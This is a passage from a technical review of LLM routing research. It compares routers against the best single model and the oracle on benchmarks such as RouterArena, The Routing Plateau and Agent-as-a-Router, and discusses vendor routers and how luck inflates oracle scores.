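OpenRouter spent about 23% less than GPT-5 on these nine datasets, but that doesn't explain the gap, because one setting of Avengers-Pro spent even less and scored 65.3%. However, Avengers-Pro had trained on questions from the same datasets, an advantage OpenRouter did not have. The result is therefore a good reason to test a commercial router before using it, but it doesn't show that OpenRouter's method is worse than the research methods. The pool of models may also have changed since.

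### Choosing the baseline in hindsight

Li and colleagues chose the best single model in hindsight, which matters most when several models are nearly tied. Suppose five models each have a long-run accuracy of 70% and are tested on 300 questions. Each model's measured score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If their errors were independent, the highest of the five scores would average about 73%. A router with a true accuracy of 72% would then seem worse than the best single model, even though an operator who picked one of the five beforehand could expect only 70%. The effect is smaller in practice because models often fail on the same questions.

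Choosing the best single model in hindsight probably made little difference in LLMRouterBench. GPT-5 led the next model in its group by 5.2 points and Qwen3-8B led its group by 2.8, so an operator who tested the models on a separate set of similar questions would very likely have picked the same two.

It matters more for the task-type table, which picks the highest of up to 20 scores on each dataset separately. The AIME test split has only 18 questions, so one lucky answer raises a model's score there by 5.6 points. A table made in advance would probably score somewhat below the 73.1% and 69.2% reported.

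The routers benefit from hindsight too, because the reported gains use whichever cost setting was most accurate on the test questions. This makes no difference for Avengers-Pro, because its best score came from the setting that ignores cost, which an operator interested only in accuracy would have chosen anyway.

### RouterArena

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems on about 8,400 questions from 23 existing datasets, using the Dewey Decimal library classification to cover a wide range of subjects. Unlike in LLMRouterBench, each router had its own pool of models, so a router can rank highly because its pool is strong, even if it chooses badly.

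GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 74.0%. Microsoft's Azure router came second with 68.1%, although it could route to models from the GPT-5 family. NotDiamond, a commercial router, scored 68.0%. Lu, Liu and colleagues report that NotDiamond was 87% as accurate as the best model available to it and cost 71% more than that model.

For most of the research routers, the paper also lists the models in the pool and gives scores for many of them on the same questions, so each of these routers can be compared with the strongest listed model in its pool. The pools date from 2023 and 2024.

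| Router | Router's accuracy | Strongest listed model in its pool |
|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 67.2% | 67.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 66.9% (DeepSeek's chat model) |
| NIRT-BERT | 62.0% | 66.9% (DeepSeek's chat model) |
| RouterBench, neural network | 61.6% | 61.9% (GPT-4, November 2023) |
| RouterBench, nearest neighbours | 58.7% | 61.9% (GPT-4, November 2023) |
| GraphRouter | 57.0% | 60.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
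| RouteLLM | 47.0% | 66.4% (GPT-4o) |
| RouterDC | 32.0% | 32.4% (a version of Llama 3 8B) |

None of the eight routers clearly beat the strongest model. The paper omits scores for a few models in the pool, so the true baseline could be higher in some rows but not lower. GraphRouter gained at least a little in LLMRouterBench but lost 3.6 points here. One likely reason is that Lu, Liu and colleagues trained each router on the data its developers had used, and not on any questions from the new test.

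RouteLLM's two results show that a router can end up hardly routing at all. Its 47.0% here equals the score of Mixtral 8x7B, the weaker of its two models, so it must have sent nearly every question to that model. In LLMRouterBench, its scores on four datasets were identical to GPT-5's, so it apparently used only the stronger model on those. Neither result is much evidence of how well it distinguishes between questions.

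RouterArena also measures how often a router picks the same model after a question is heavily reworded or typing errors are added. Azure's router did so for 54% of 420 questions and a router called vLLM-SR for 35%. RouteLLM scored 100%, but so would any router that always picks one model. The changed choices suggest that many routing decisions depend on wording that has little to do with which model is best. A changed choice is not necessarily a mistake, though, since several models may be able to answer the question.

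Since the paper was published, several newer routers have passed GPT-5 on RouterArena's leaderboard. Around June 2026, Sqwish had 76.4%, Weave 76.3%, OrcaRouter 75.5%, Nadir 74.9% and GPT-5 74.0%. Azure's router had risen to 72.8%. These scores do not show that routing improved accuracy, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the leaderboard does not show how well the best model in each newer pool would have done alone. When the company LiteLLM ran RouterArena's questions on a newer model, Claude Opus 5, the model scored 78.5%, more than any of these routers.

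Training on the test questions is another risk. Weave's router once led the leaderboard with 79.3%, but a maintainer, yl231, removed it after its author confirmed that it had been trained on the full test set (*Remove Weave Router from leaderboard per no-training policy*). The version Weave later resubmitted scored 3 points lower, though other parts of the system may also have changed.

### The router in GPT-5

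OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router built into ChatGPT. The router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. The choice depended on how complex the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had explicitly asked for more thought. Within days, OpenAI let paying users choose between the two models from a menu. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model. They got the fast model by default but could still ask for reasoning.

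This reversal is weak evidence about accuracy. The reasoning model was better at difficult questions, so the router was largely meant to avoid using it when a fast answer would do. Sending everything to the fast model is quicker and cheaper, but probably makes answers to hard questions less accurate.

RouterArena does not show how well GPT-5's router worked, because its GPT-5 entry is probably a test of one model. Lu, Liu and colleagues list the entry among the commercial routers, but its score of 74.0% matches the score they give for GPT-5 as a single model, and the leaderboard leaves its routing-quality columns blank. The entry is better read as a strong single-model baseline that the other 11 systems failed to beat.

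### Vendors' tests of their own routers

LiteLLM makes software that passes requests to different companies' models. Its router estimates how complex a request is and sends it to one of three Claude models: Haiku 4.5 (2025) for simple requests, Sonnet 5 (2026) for medium ones and Opus 5 (2026) for the hardest. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced a similar product on 30 September in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). Cloudflare's classifier scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). All the results below are the vendors' own.

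| Vendor's test | Router | Strongest model alone | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, RouterArena's questions (8,399) | 68.6% | 78.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 74.5% |
| LiteLLM, six public benchmarks (220 tasks) | 91.8% | 94.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 40.4% |
| LiteLLM, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21 tasks) | 16 of 21 | 16 of 21 (Claude Opus 5) | 27% |
| Cloudflare, its own benchmark | 10 points lower | Claude Opus 5.5 | about two-thirds |

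Routing was not more accurate than the strongest model in any of these tests. LiteLLM describes its result on RouterArena's questions as 87.3% of "frontier quality". The share of wrong answers rose from 21.5% with the strongest model to 31.4% with the router, an increase of nearly half. The router sent 79% of these questions to Haiku and only 4% to Opus. A different threshold would probably have given higher accuracy and smaller savings.

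On the 220 tasks from public benchmarks, the router solved 202 and Opus solved 208, a difference of six that chance could explain. Three of those six tasks came from competition mathematics, where the router had sent 19 of 40 problems to Haiku. Both systems solved 39 of 40 school mathematics problems. The router beat Opus on one coding test by 40 problems to 39, a difference too small to be meaningful.

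The 21 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which require an agent to work at a computer's command line, are too few to establish that the two systems are equally accurate, because one task changes the score by almost 5 percentage points. LiteLLM also tried several versions of the router on the same tasks, and choosing among them after seeing the results may overstate the accuracy of the one reported. For example, a version that used GPT-4o mini as its classifier solved 14 tasks when it saw only the latest message and 16 when it saw the last three.

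In its largest simulations, LiteLLM estimated savings of about 65% on 12,000 general conversations and on 2,056 conversations between developers and a chatbot, but it did not measure whether the answers were still right.

Cloudflare's ten-point figure is similar to LiteLLM's result on RouterArena's questions, although the two used different tasks and baselines. InfoQ also reports that some practitioners doubt whether Cloudflare's router can keep track of the stakes during a long agent session. A short request such as "go ahead" looks simple on its own, but it may approve a risky change discussed many messages earlier.

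For these products, the useful comparison is between the money saved and the cost of the extra errors on the operator's own tasks. Even Microsoft's guide to its own router, *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026), recommends that customers evaluate cost and quality on their own workload.

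## Why routers fall short of choosing perfectly

The most accurate routers in LLMRouterBench scored 17 to 20 points below the oracle. Routers lose some of those points because they can't predict from a question which model will solve it. Some of the gap would remain with any router, because the oracle's score also counts answers that a model got right by luck. Researchers disagree about how large each part is, and therefore about how much a better router could gain.

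### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They combined most methods with six encoders, the language models that turn a question into an embedding, and tuned each combination on separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the encoders, with cost ignored.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best router | Nearest neighbours | Best router's gap to oracle |
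|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 14.3 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 30.5 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 12.7 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 11.1 points |

The average scores of the top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another, and the differences were not statistically significant. A plain nearest-neighbour router was among the top three on every benchmark. The best individual combinations of method and encoder scored slightly above these averages but were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

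These routers' gains over the best single model varied widely. On EmbedLLM, the oracle beat the best single model by about 37 points and the best router by about 30, so routing gained about 7 points. On RouterBench, TagRouter and IRT-Router have different designs but both scored exactly 80.27% with most encoders, which suggests that they sent every question to the same model. If that was the best single model, as the reported gaps imply, the best router beat it by only about 0.1 points.

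### Knowing the strong models but not the right one

Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and learn little about which model will solve a particular question. Their main evidence comes from hard questions, which they define as those only a few models answer correctly (at most three of the nine in Nine-by-30k). Routers chose each model at almost the same rate on hard questions as on all questions, and chose the strongest model by far the most often, although the correct answers to hard questions were spread much more evenly across the models. Hard questions made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap between routers and perfect choice. Li and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gap in LLMRouterBench to routers missing the one model that had the right answer.

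Some of this pattern follows from the definition of a hard question. A random choice is wrong two times in three when three of nine models are right, but only one time in nine when eight are right, so any router would do worse on hard questions. More tellingly, the nearest-neighbour router was right on only 34% of the hard questions in Nine-by-30k, where random choice could reach 33% at most.

The researchers also measured how well routers rank models, using a score called concordance. For each question, they form every possible pair of one model that answered correctly and one that didn't. They then calculate

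concordance = (pairs in which the correct model has the higher predicted score + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The nearest-neighbours router scored between 0.665 and 0.887, depending on the benchmark, and none of the 11 other routers compared beat it by more than 0.006.

A router can have a concordance well above 0.5 without having learned anything about individual questions. In the tutoring service's first five questions, the generalist solved numbers 1, 3 and 4, the algebra specialist 1 and 2, and the coding specialist only 5. Each question gives two pairs of a model that solved it and a model that didn't, so there are ten pairs in all. A router that ignores the question and always ranks the generalist first, the algebra specialist second and the coding specialist third gets seven of the ten right, a concordance of 0.7.

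Two routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions, yet the typical difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. In most disagreements, both chosen models were right or both were wrong. In the rest, only one was right, and each router had chosen it about half the time. If routers could identify the right model for a question, the better routers should have chosen it more often in these cases.

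### Routing collapse

According to Lu and colleagues, Lai and Ye showed in *When Routing Collapses* (2026) that trained routers tend to settle on a few models. EquiRouter, a router from that paper, averaged 76.79% over the five benchmarks, slightly below nearest neighbours at 76.95%.

HybridLLM looks like an extreme case. On every benchmark, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places with all six encoders. If it had used the encoder's output, changing the encoder would almost certainly have changed at least a few of its choices. It probably made the same choice every time, and a poor one, since its average was about 11 points below the best methods.

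Collapsing onto the strongest model, or sending it every question, can be the most accurate policy for a router that cannot tell questions apart. Suppose three models answer 70%, 60% and 55% of a group of questions correctly, and the wording of a question doesn't show which models will answer it correctly. Sending every question to the first model gives 70% accuracy, while dividing the questions among the three in proportion to their accuracy gives about 62%. Forcing the router to use the other models more would therefore lower accuracy unless it also had better information about which model would succeed on each question.

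### More data, larger encoders and fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues tested whether routers simply need more training by increasing the training set for Nine-by-30k from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, with the same nine models and test questions. They also tripled the encoder's size and fine-tuned it along with the router, instead of leaving it fixed. The table shows the average gain for eight routers.

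| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 points |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 points |
| More data | 0.47 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 points |
| All three | 1.24 points |

Individual routers gained between 0.31 and 2.13 points but were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and larger encoder, but no fine-tuning, matched the 69.4% average of the eight fine-tuned routers.

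This is good evidence that more training of the same kind won't close the gap, but it covers a limited range of questions and encoders. About two-thirds of the test questions were reading comprehension and general question answering, and only 128 were mathematics and 16 were code. The fine-tuned encoders had at most 340 million parameters. NVIDIA's router used the activations of a 122-billion-parameter model and beat nearest neighbours by about 5 points when choosing among leading models. Much larger encoders may therefore detect something that small ones miss.

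Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router evidence from an attempt at the question, such as the beginning of a model's answer or the model's confidence in that answer. A model may run into trouble that the wording of the question doesn't reveal. Such a router would work more like a cascade, since at least one model would have to start answering before the router chose.

### How much a task-type table recovers

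In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, published in August 2026, Janghoon Lee measured how much of the gap a task-type table can recover. The study's 14 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its 294 questions covered seven task types:

- general knowledge;
- school mathematics;
- following instructions;
- extracting data from documents;
- calling tools;
- recognising that no available tool fits the request;
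- coding.

Every model answered 14 questions of each type in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee counted an answer as right only if the model was right in both of two identical runs.

| Policy | Right answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
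| Table that Lee adopted | 262 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle beats the best single model by 29 questions. Choosing by task type recovers 21 of them, and adding language recovers two more. Five of the remaining six are in coding. Before scoring the results, Lee decided to build a learned router only if the oracle led by at least 5 percentage points. It led by 9.9 points, but Lee still didn't build one because the table left so little to gain.

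The adopted table scores six questions below the best possible one because Lee chose a cheaper model in six combinations of task type and language. In each, the top model led the cheaper one by a single question, and the lead did not hold in both runs, so Lee treated the result as a tie. The adopted table still beat Claude Opus 5 by 17 questions, or 5.8 points.

That margin is probably too high, because Lee built the table and scored it on the same questions. For each task type, the table picks the best of 14 models based on their results on only 42 question-and-language combinations. If the winning model in each of the seven types got one answer right by luck, that would account for a third of the 21 questions recovered. Lee also chose the tie-breaking rule after seeing the results.

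The study can't separate the effect of a task type from the effect of its source either. All the coding questions came from LiveCodeBench, for example, so the model listed in the table for coding may be the best on LiveCodeBench but not on coding in general. An operator whose users write a different kind of code might need a different table. Lee says using two sources for each task type would separate the two effects.

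Task type accounts for much less of the gap in other benchmarks. In LLMRouterBench, using the best model for each dataset recovered about a fifth of the gap among the small models and a sixth among the flagship models, compared with almost three-quarters for Lee's table. One likely reason is that Lee's task types differ more from one another. Calling a tool and solving an arithmetic problem require different abilities, whereas many benchmark datasets are variations on answering a question. Lee's title therefore describes these 294 questions well but shouldn't be read as a general rule.

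### Scores that change between identical runs

Lee had set the models to avoid random choices, but 5.37% of scores still changed between the two runs. Of the 221 changes, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Coding was the least stable task, with about 12% of its scores changing, while only one score changed in mathematics. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

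Lee points out that the six questions left after choosing by task type and language are 2.0% of the total, less than the 5.37% that changed between runs. The comparison is loose, as Lee acknowledges, because the first figure counts questions and the second counts pairs of a model and a question. Lee had also removed some of the noise before counting those six, by requiring models to be right twice. The small remainder is a good reason not to build a router for this workload, but its size doesn't prove that it is noise.

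### How luck raises the oracle's score

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this can raise the oracle's expected score above that of any router that chooses one model, even a router given each model's exact chance of success. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving a question. A router has to choose one before either answers, so its expected score is at best 50%. The oracle uses one recorded answer from each model and succeeds if either is correct, which happens 75% of the time if the models' errors are independent.

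Let p(m) be model m's chance of solving the question. Chen compares two quantities:

- the one-choice ceiling, which is the largest p(m);
- the any-correct oracle, which is 1 minus the product of all the models' chances of failing, 1 − p(m).

The difference between the one-choice ceiling and the oracle is the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the chance that at least one other model succeeds. With ten models that each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the ceiling is 10% and the oracle reaches 65%.

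The second quantity is based on the assumption that the models' random errors are independent. If the two 50% models always succeeded on the same attempts, the oracle would also score 50%. If they never succeeded on the same attempt, it would score 100%.

To measure the difference, Chen used 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 small open models.

| Test | Best single model | One-choice ceiling | Any-correct oracle | Out of any router's reach |
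|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.1 points |

The last column equals 12% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on GSM8K, 41% on MATH-500 and 14% on GPQA Diamond. The values in that column may be slightly too low, because picking the highest of several noisy scores in hindsight raises the one-choice ceiling.

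Chen also trained a simple nearest-neighbour router on 300 of the MATH-500 problems, tuned it on 100 and tested it on the remaining 100. The router scored 79.7%, slightly below the 80.0% for the model that had done best on the training problems. It was 8.6 points below the oracle. Any router that chooses one model would fall at least 3.3 points short of the oracle, which accounts for 38% of that gap. The example mainly illustrates the calculation, because the test set was small and Chen had already inspected the data in earlier work.

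With stronger models, both parts of the gap can be small. Chen (2026, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*) ran three newer models 30 times on each MATH-500 problem. The best of them, Nemotron Nano, scored 96.1%. The one-choice ceiling was 97.4%, so even a perfect router could have gained only about 1.3 points. The any-correct oracle added another 0.6. Running Nemotron Nano three times and counting any correct answer gave 98.0%, the same as running each of the three models once. The oracle's gain can therefore come from extra attempts alone, even if the models are good at the same things.

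An oracle based on one recorded answer per model is also unstable. Its score ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 answers Chen used, a spread almost as large as the gain available to a perfect router.

### How far the two accounts agree

Lu and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the gap between the oracle and their best router. They collected ten answers to each of the 5,000 test questions from each of the nine models, and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which reduced its lead over the best router's original score from 14.3 to 13.3 points. About 93% of the gap remained.

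This does not contradict Chen's argument, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose the best model for a question is right on six attempts out of ten. The majority rule scores the question 1, while the one-choice ceiling scores it 0.6, the expected score from a single answer. If the model is right on four attempts out of ten, the majority rule scores the question 0 and the ceiling scores it 0.4. An oracle score based on majorities can therefore be higher or lower than the best score a router could reach.

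Lu and colleagues also did not recalculate the router's score under the majority rule, so the 68.4% still reflects single answers. The 93% is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the gap is repeatable. A proper comparison would require calculating Chen's ceiling from the same ten answers and scoring the routers on them too.

Despite these differences, most of the gap usually remains when the runs are repeated. In Chen's data, between 59% and 88% of the distance from the best single model to the oracle lies below the one-choice ceiling. In Lee's study, the gap was 31 questions in the first run, 25 in the second, and 29 when models had to be right both times. Luck is a serious problem for small gaps and for tests like MATH-500, but it does not explain most of the 14-point gap in Nine-by-30k.

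### Repeatable differences that no router can predict

A difference between models can be repeatable and still be useless to a router. Suppose 11 models can only guess at four-option questions, but each gives the same guess whenever a question is repeated. If their guesses are independent, at least one model will be right on 96% of the questions. The one-choice ceiling is then 96%, but a router that can't predict which model will be right will pick a correct answer only 25% of the time.

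Luck of this kind may explain part of the result on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test on which the best model scored 50.4% and the one-choice ceiling was 82.7%. Neither repeated sampling nor a majority rule can remove that luck. The benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau* also contain many multiple-choice questions.

The results also depend on how a program reads the answers. Chen scored the same GPQA Diamond responses with three programs, and the gap between the best single model and the one-choice ceiling ranged from 32 to 39 points. Answer format may again account for some apparent differences in ability.

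*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that an oracle gap proves only that different models answer different questions correctly, not that any rule could pick the right model before the models answer. A router's failure doesn't prove that no such rule exists, because it shows only that this router's method and inputs were not enough.

One way to check for real specialisation is to choose the best model for each question using one set of answers, then score that choice on another set. When *VidRouteBench* (2026) applied this test to systems that generate video, 47% of the apparent gap remained. Routers could also predict part of the difference from the prompt. The options included cheaper and more expensive settings, and a cheap setting is visibly good enough for some prompts. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models on a different benchmark,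 RewardBench.

*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. The oracle, which always picks the best version for each input, appeared to beat the best single version by 0.113, but sampling noise alone could produce 0.096 of that, and routing brought no detectable improvement. In a control experiment with predictable specialisation, a router recovered about half the gap. Because both tests use stored answers, an operator can run them before building a router.

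## Results in coding, mathematics, science, engineering and medicine

A routed system usually has other features that can raise accuracy without any routing, such as running code, reviewing its own answers or putting the same question to several models. To show that routing itself improved accuracy, a study has to give a strong single model the same tools and number of attempts, and then change only how the system assigns tasks, but few studies do both.

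### Coding

Zhou, Tang and colleagues come close for short programming tasks in *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026). They gathered about 10,000 tasks of nine kinds, such as fixing bugs and designing algorithms, and ran eight models on them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They developed their routers on 7,080 of the tasks and tested them on 2,919 others. Each model answered each task once, so the routed systems had no more attempts at a task than a single model.

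| System | Average score | Compared with best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.75% | −5.08 |
| Prompted router | 41.41% | −2.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best single model) | 43.83% | – |
| Task-type table | 47.50% | +3.67 |
| Prompted router with past results | 47.74% | +3.91 |
| ACRouter | 49.98% | +6.15 |
| Oracle | 57.00% | +13.17 |

The researchers first gave the prompted router, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the task and a short description of each model. When they added every model's average score on each kind of task, the router did about as well as the task-type table, which uses the same scores.

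The table's whole lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes from one kind of task, writing tests for code. The table used Claude Opus 4.6 itself for three of the nine kinds and another model for these six:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 38.8% | 78.9% (Qwen3-Max) |
| Data science | 10.9% | 15.1% (Kimi-K2.5) |
| Refactoring | 61.2% | 65.2% (GPT-5.4) |
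| Explaining code | 19.0% | 18.5% (Kimi-K2.5) |
| Algorithm design | 27.5% | 26.5% (GLM-5) |
| Bug fixing | 72.2% | 60.7% (GLM-5) |

The table's average lead of 3.7 points over Claude Opus 4.6 comes entirely from test writing, where a 40-point difference adds about 4.5 points to the average across nine kinds of task. On the other eight kinds together, the table did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, so an operator whose users never ask for tests would have gained nothing from it. Zhou and colleagues ran the code to score six of the nine kinds, but they scored test writing with indirect measures and an AI judge. Both Claude models scored about 39% on test writing and GPT-5.4 scored 74%, so part of the gap may come from how the scoring method treats the form of an answer.

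The table's losses with GLM-5 occurred because the model had no recorded answer for about 14.5% of the tasks, and the researchers counted each missing answer as wrong. On the development tasks, GLM-5 had been the best of the eight models at algorithm design (47.2%) and bug fixing (72.8%), so the table routed those tasks to it. If the table had used the second-best models on the development tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus for algorithm design and Claude Opus 4.6 for bug fixing, it would have scored about 50%.

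This affects how to read the result for ACRouter, the researchers' own system. ACRouter combines a lookup of the ten most similar past tasks with the task-type table and the vote of a small fine-tuned model. A verifier parses the code, runs it in a sandbox where possible, and stores a score that informs later choices. ACRouter beat the table's actual score by 2.5 points, but only matched what the table would have scored with its second choices. Much of its advantage may therefore come from detecting that GLM-5 was failing. This is useful because real models do go offline or return nothing, but an operator could get much of the same benefit from a rule that tries the second choice whenever the first returns no answer.

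The study doesn't show which part of ACRouter helps. The small fine-tuned model alone scored 46.41% and a nearest-neighbour router with a fixed memory scored 47.18%, both lower than the table's score. Five of the seven prompted routers became less accurate when the researchers gave them a memory that grew as the routers worked.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompted routers lack information more than reasoning ability, because giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 past results raised its score as a router by 6.3 points. Part of that gain may have another source, since the original prompt told the router to weigh quality against price and to prefer cheaper models when quality was similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also an unusually poor router. With the same prompt and no past results, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 46.87%, less than a point below the table. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest coding model in the pool,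 was the worst of the eight routers at 39.27%. The choice of routing model therefore changed the score by up to 7.6 points, more than past results did.

### Coding agents

The researchers also tested ACRouter on longer tasks, in which an agent has to explore a code repository, edit several files and pass the project's tests. No router had seen tasks like these. ACRouter solved 62.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.1%. In a later run, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0%. It was already in ACRouter's pool, so on these figures the operator would have done better to use GPT-5.4 for every task.

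The comparison isn't exact. ACRouter probably chose among older results for GPT-5.4 and might have scored higher with the new ones. The number of tasks is also unclear. The paper gives 176, but 57.14% of 176 is not a whole number, while the original scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 112. If 112 is right, ACRouter's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was six tasks.

Even the oracle, calculated from the original runs, solved only 75.9% of the tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4 alone in its later run. Five different models came first on at least one kind of single-turn task, but rankings on the repository tasks reflected general coding ability much more clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 49.1%, and every model below it solved less than 30%. Variety in a pool like this can add little to a router's results, while choosing a weak model can lower them a lot.

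### Contests in mathematics and physics

*SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose coordinator reads each problem and sends it to a team of agents for mathematics, physics, chemistry or general exam questions. In the experiments, all the teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro by default. The system earned 36 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just above the average gold medallist's 35.94. On the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad problems it earned 264 of 320, while the best human contestant earned 199.

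These scores provide almost no evidence about routing, because each contest covers a single subject. The coordinator only has to recognise a mathematics problem as mathematics, and a menu of four subjects would work equally well.

Repeated checking is a more likely source of the gains. In the mathematics team, one agent writes a solution, a second improves it and a third reviews it. They repeat this until the solution passes a set number of reviews. Li and colleagues built some of the teams from existing open-source systems, including a pipeline of repeated verification and correction by Huang and Yang, who had already reported gold-medal performance at the same Olympiad with a system for mathematics alone.

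The researchers could have separated the effect of checking from that of routing by giving every problem to one team with the same number of reviews. They also report no contest score for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They compare SciAgent and Gemini directly on only one question, worth half a point, from the 2024 International Physics Olympiad. It asks for the spread of a photon's frequency when the excited state lasts for a time τ. SciAgent gave the expected estimate, 1/τ. Gemini gave 1/(2τ) because it started from a version of the uncertainty principle with an extra factor of two. One question is far too little evidence that the system reasons better than the model it uses.

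### Recruiting models by skill

Science exams that mix many subjects are a harder test of routing. *Skill-Based Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Skill-MoE, which, despite its name, combines whole models. Its pool has 16 open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model first lists the skills each practice question needs, such as algebra or thermodynamics. Every model in the pool then attempts the question. Its score for each of those skills goes up by one point if it answers correctly and down by one if it doesn't.

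For a new question, the router adds up each model's points for the skills involved. A model with +3 in algebra, +5 in calculus and −2 in geometry would total 6 for a question that needs all three. The router then multiplies this total by a measure of the model's overall strength. It draws three models at random, favouring those with higher scores, and can draw the same model more than once. All three answer, and another model, the aggregator, reads their reasoning and writes the final answer.

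The fairest single-model baseline is the majority answer from five runs of the pool model that did best on the practice questions. This takes about as many calls as Skill-MoE.

| Test | Skill-MoE | Best pool model, five votes | Best larger model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME, 30 questions) | 68.9% | 67.8% | 76.7% (R1-Qwen-32B) |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro, 2,100) | 63.7% | 56.7% | 71.5% (Qwen2.5-72B) |
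| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, 198) | 57.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% (R1-Qwen-32B) |
| Medical exams (MedMCQA, 4,183) | 59.4% | 56.9% | 69.0% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 8.15 points over the best multi-agent baseline. Compared with five votes by a single model, the gain is 3.7 points. It is largest on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and smallest on AIME, where it amounts to a third of a question.

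The average also makes Skill-MoE look stronger than the larger models, each of which did very badly on one test. Skill-MoE averaged 62.4% over the four tests, compared with 56.9% for R1-Qwen-32B and 54.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. But Qwen2.5-72B solved only 26% of the AIME problems, and R1-Qwen-32B scored 24.7% on the medical exams, no better than guessing among four options and well below the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. The format of its answers may explain that low score. Routing by task type, with R1-Qwen-32B for mathematics and graduate-level science and Qwen2.5-72B for the other two tests, would have averaged 69.8%. This choice of models relies on already knowing the scores, but it needs only one answer per question.

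A further experiment separates the effect of recruiting from that of the aggregator.

| Who answers | How the answers combine | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pool model, three times | majority vote | 58.4% | 53.3% |
| Best pool model, three times | aggregator | 61.2% | 54.4% |
| Three recruited models | majority vote | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Three recruited models | aggregator | 63.7% | 57.8% |

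On MMLU-Pro, recruiting adds 2.3 points with a majority vote and 2.5 with the aggregator, a little less than half of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, it adds nothing with a vote and 3.4 points with the aggregator. Those 3.4 points equal about seven questions, and Skill-MoE's score varied by about two points between runs. The router also had few models to choose from on GPQA Diamond, because it dropped those it seldom recruited to save loading time. Only two remained, both trained to reason at length. Accuracy was 57.8% with these two models and 55.3% with the full pool.

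A poor choice of aggregator can also eliminate the benefit. With a randomly chosen aggregator, Skill-MoE scored 52.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the 54.9% that the best model in the pool scored with a single answer.

Choosing models by skill seems to carry over to new material better than a fixed choice of models does. On about 4,400 olympiad mathematics problems, Skill-MoE scored 49.3% and the best alternative 34.5% when every method had to rely on practice results from MMLU-Pro, a general test. When the practice results came from AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores were 52.0% and 48.8%. A general test is a poor basis for picking three models for mathematics, but skill profiles still let the router find models that are good at it. An operator who already knows that the workload is mathematics can get most of that benefit without a router. The study doesn't compare recruiting by skill with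 a table based on MMLU-Pro's 14 subject labels, so the value of the finer categories remains unclear.

### A router for genomics questions

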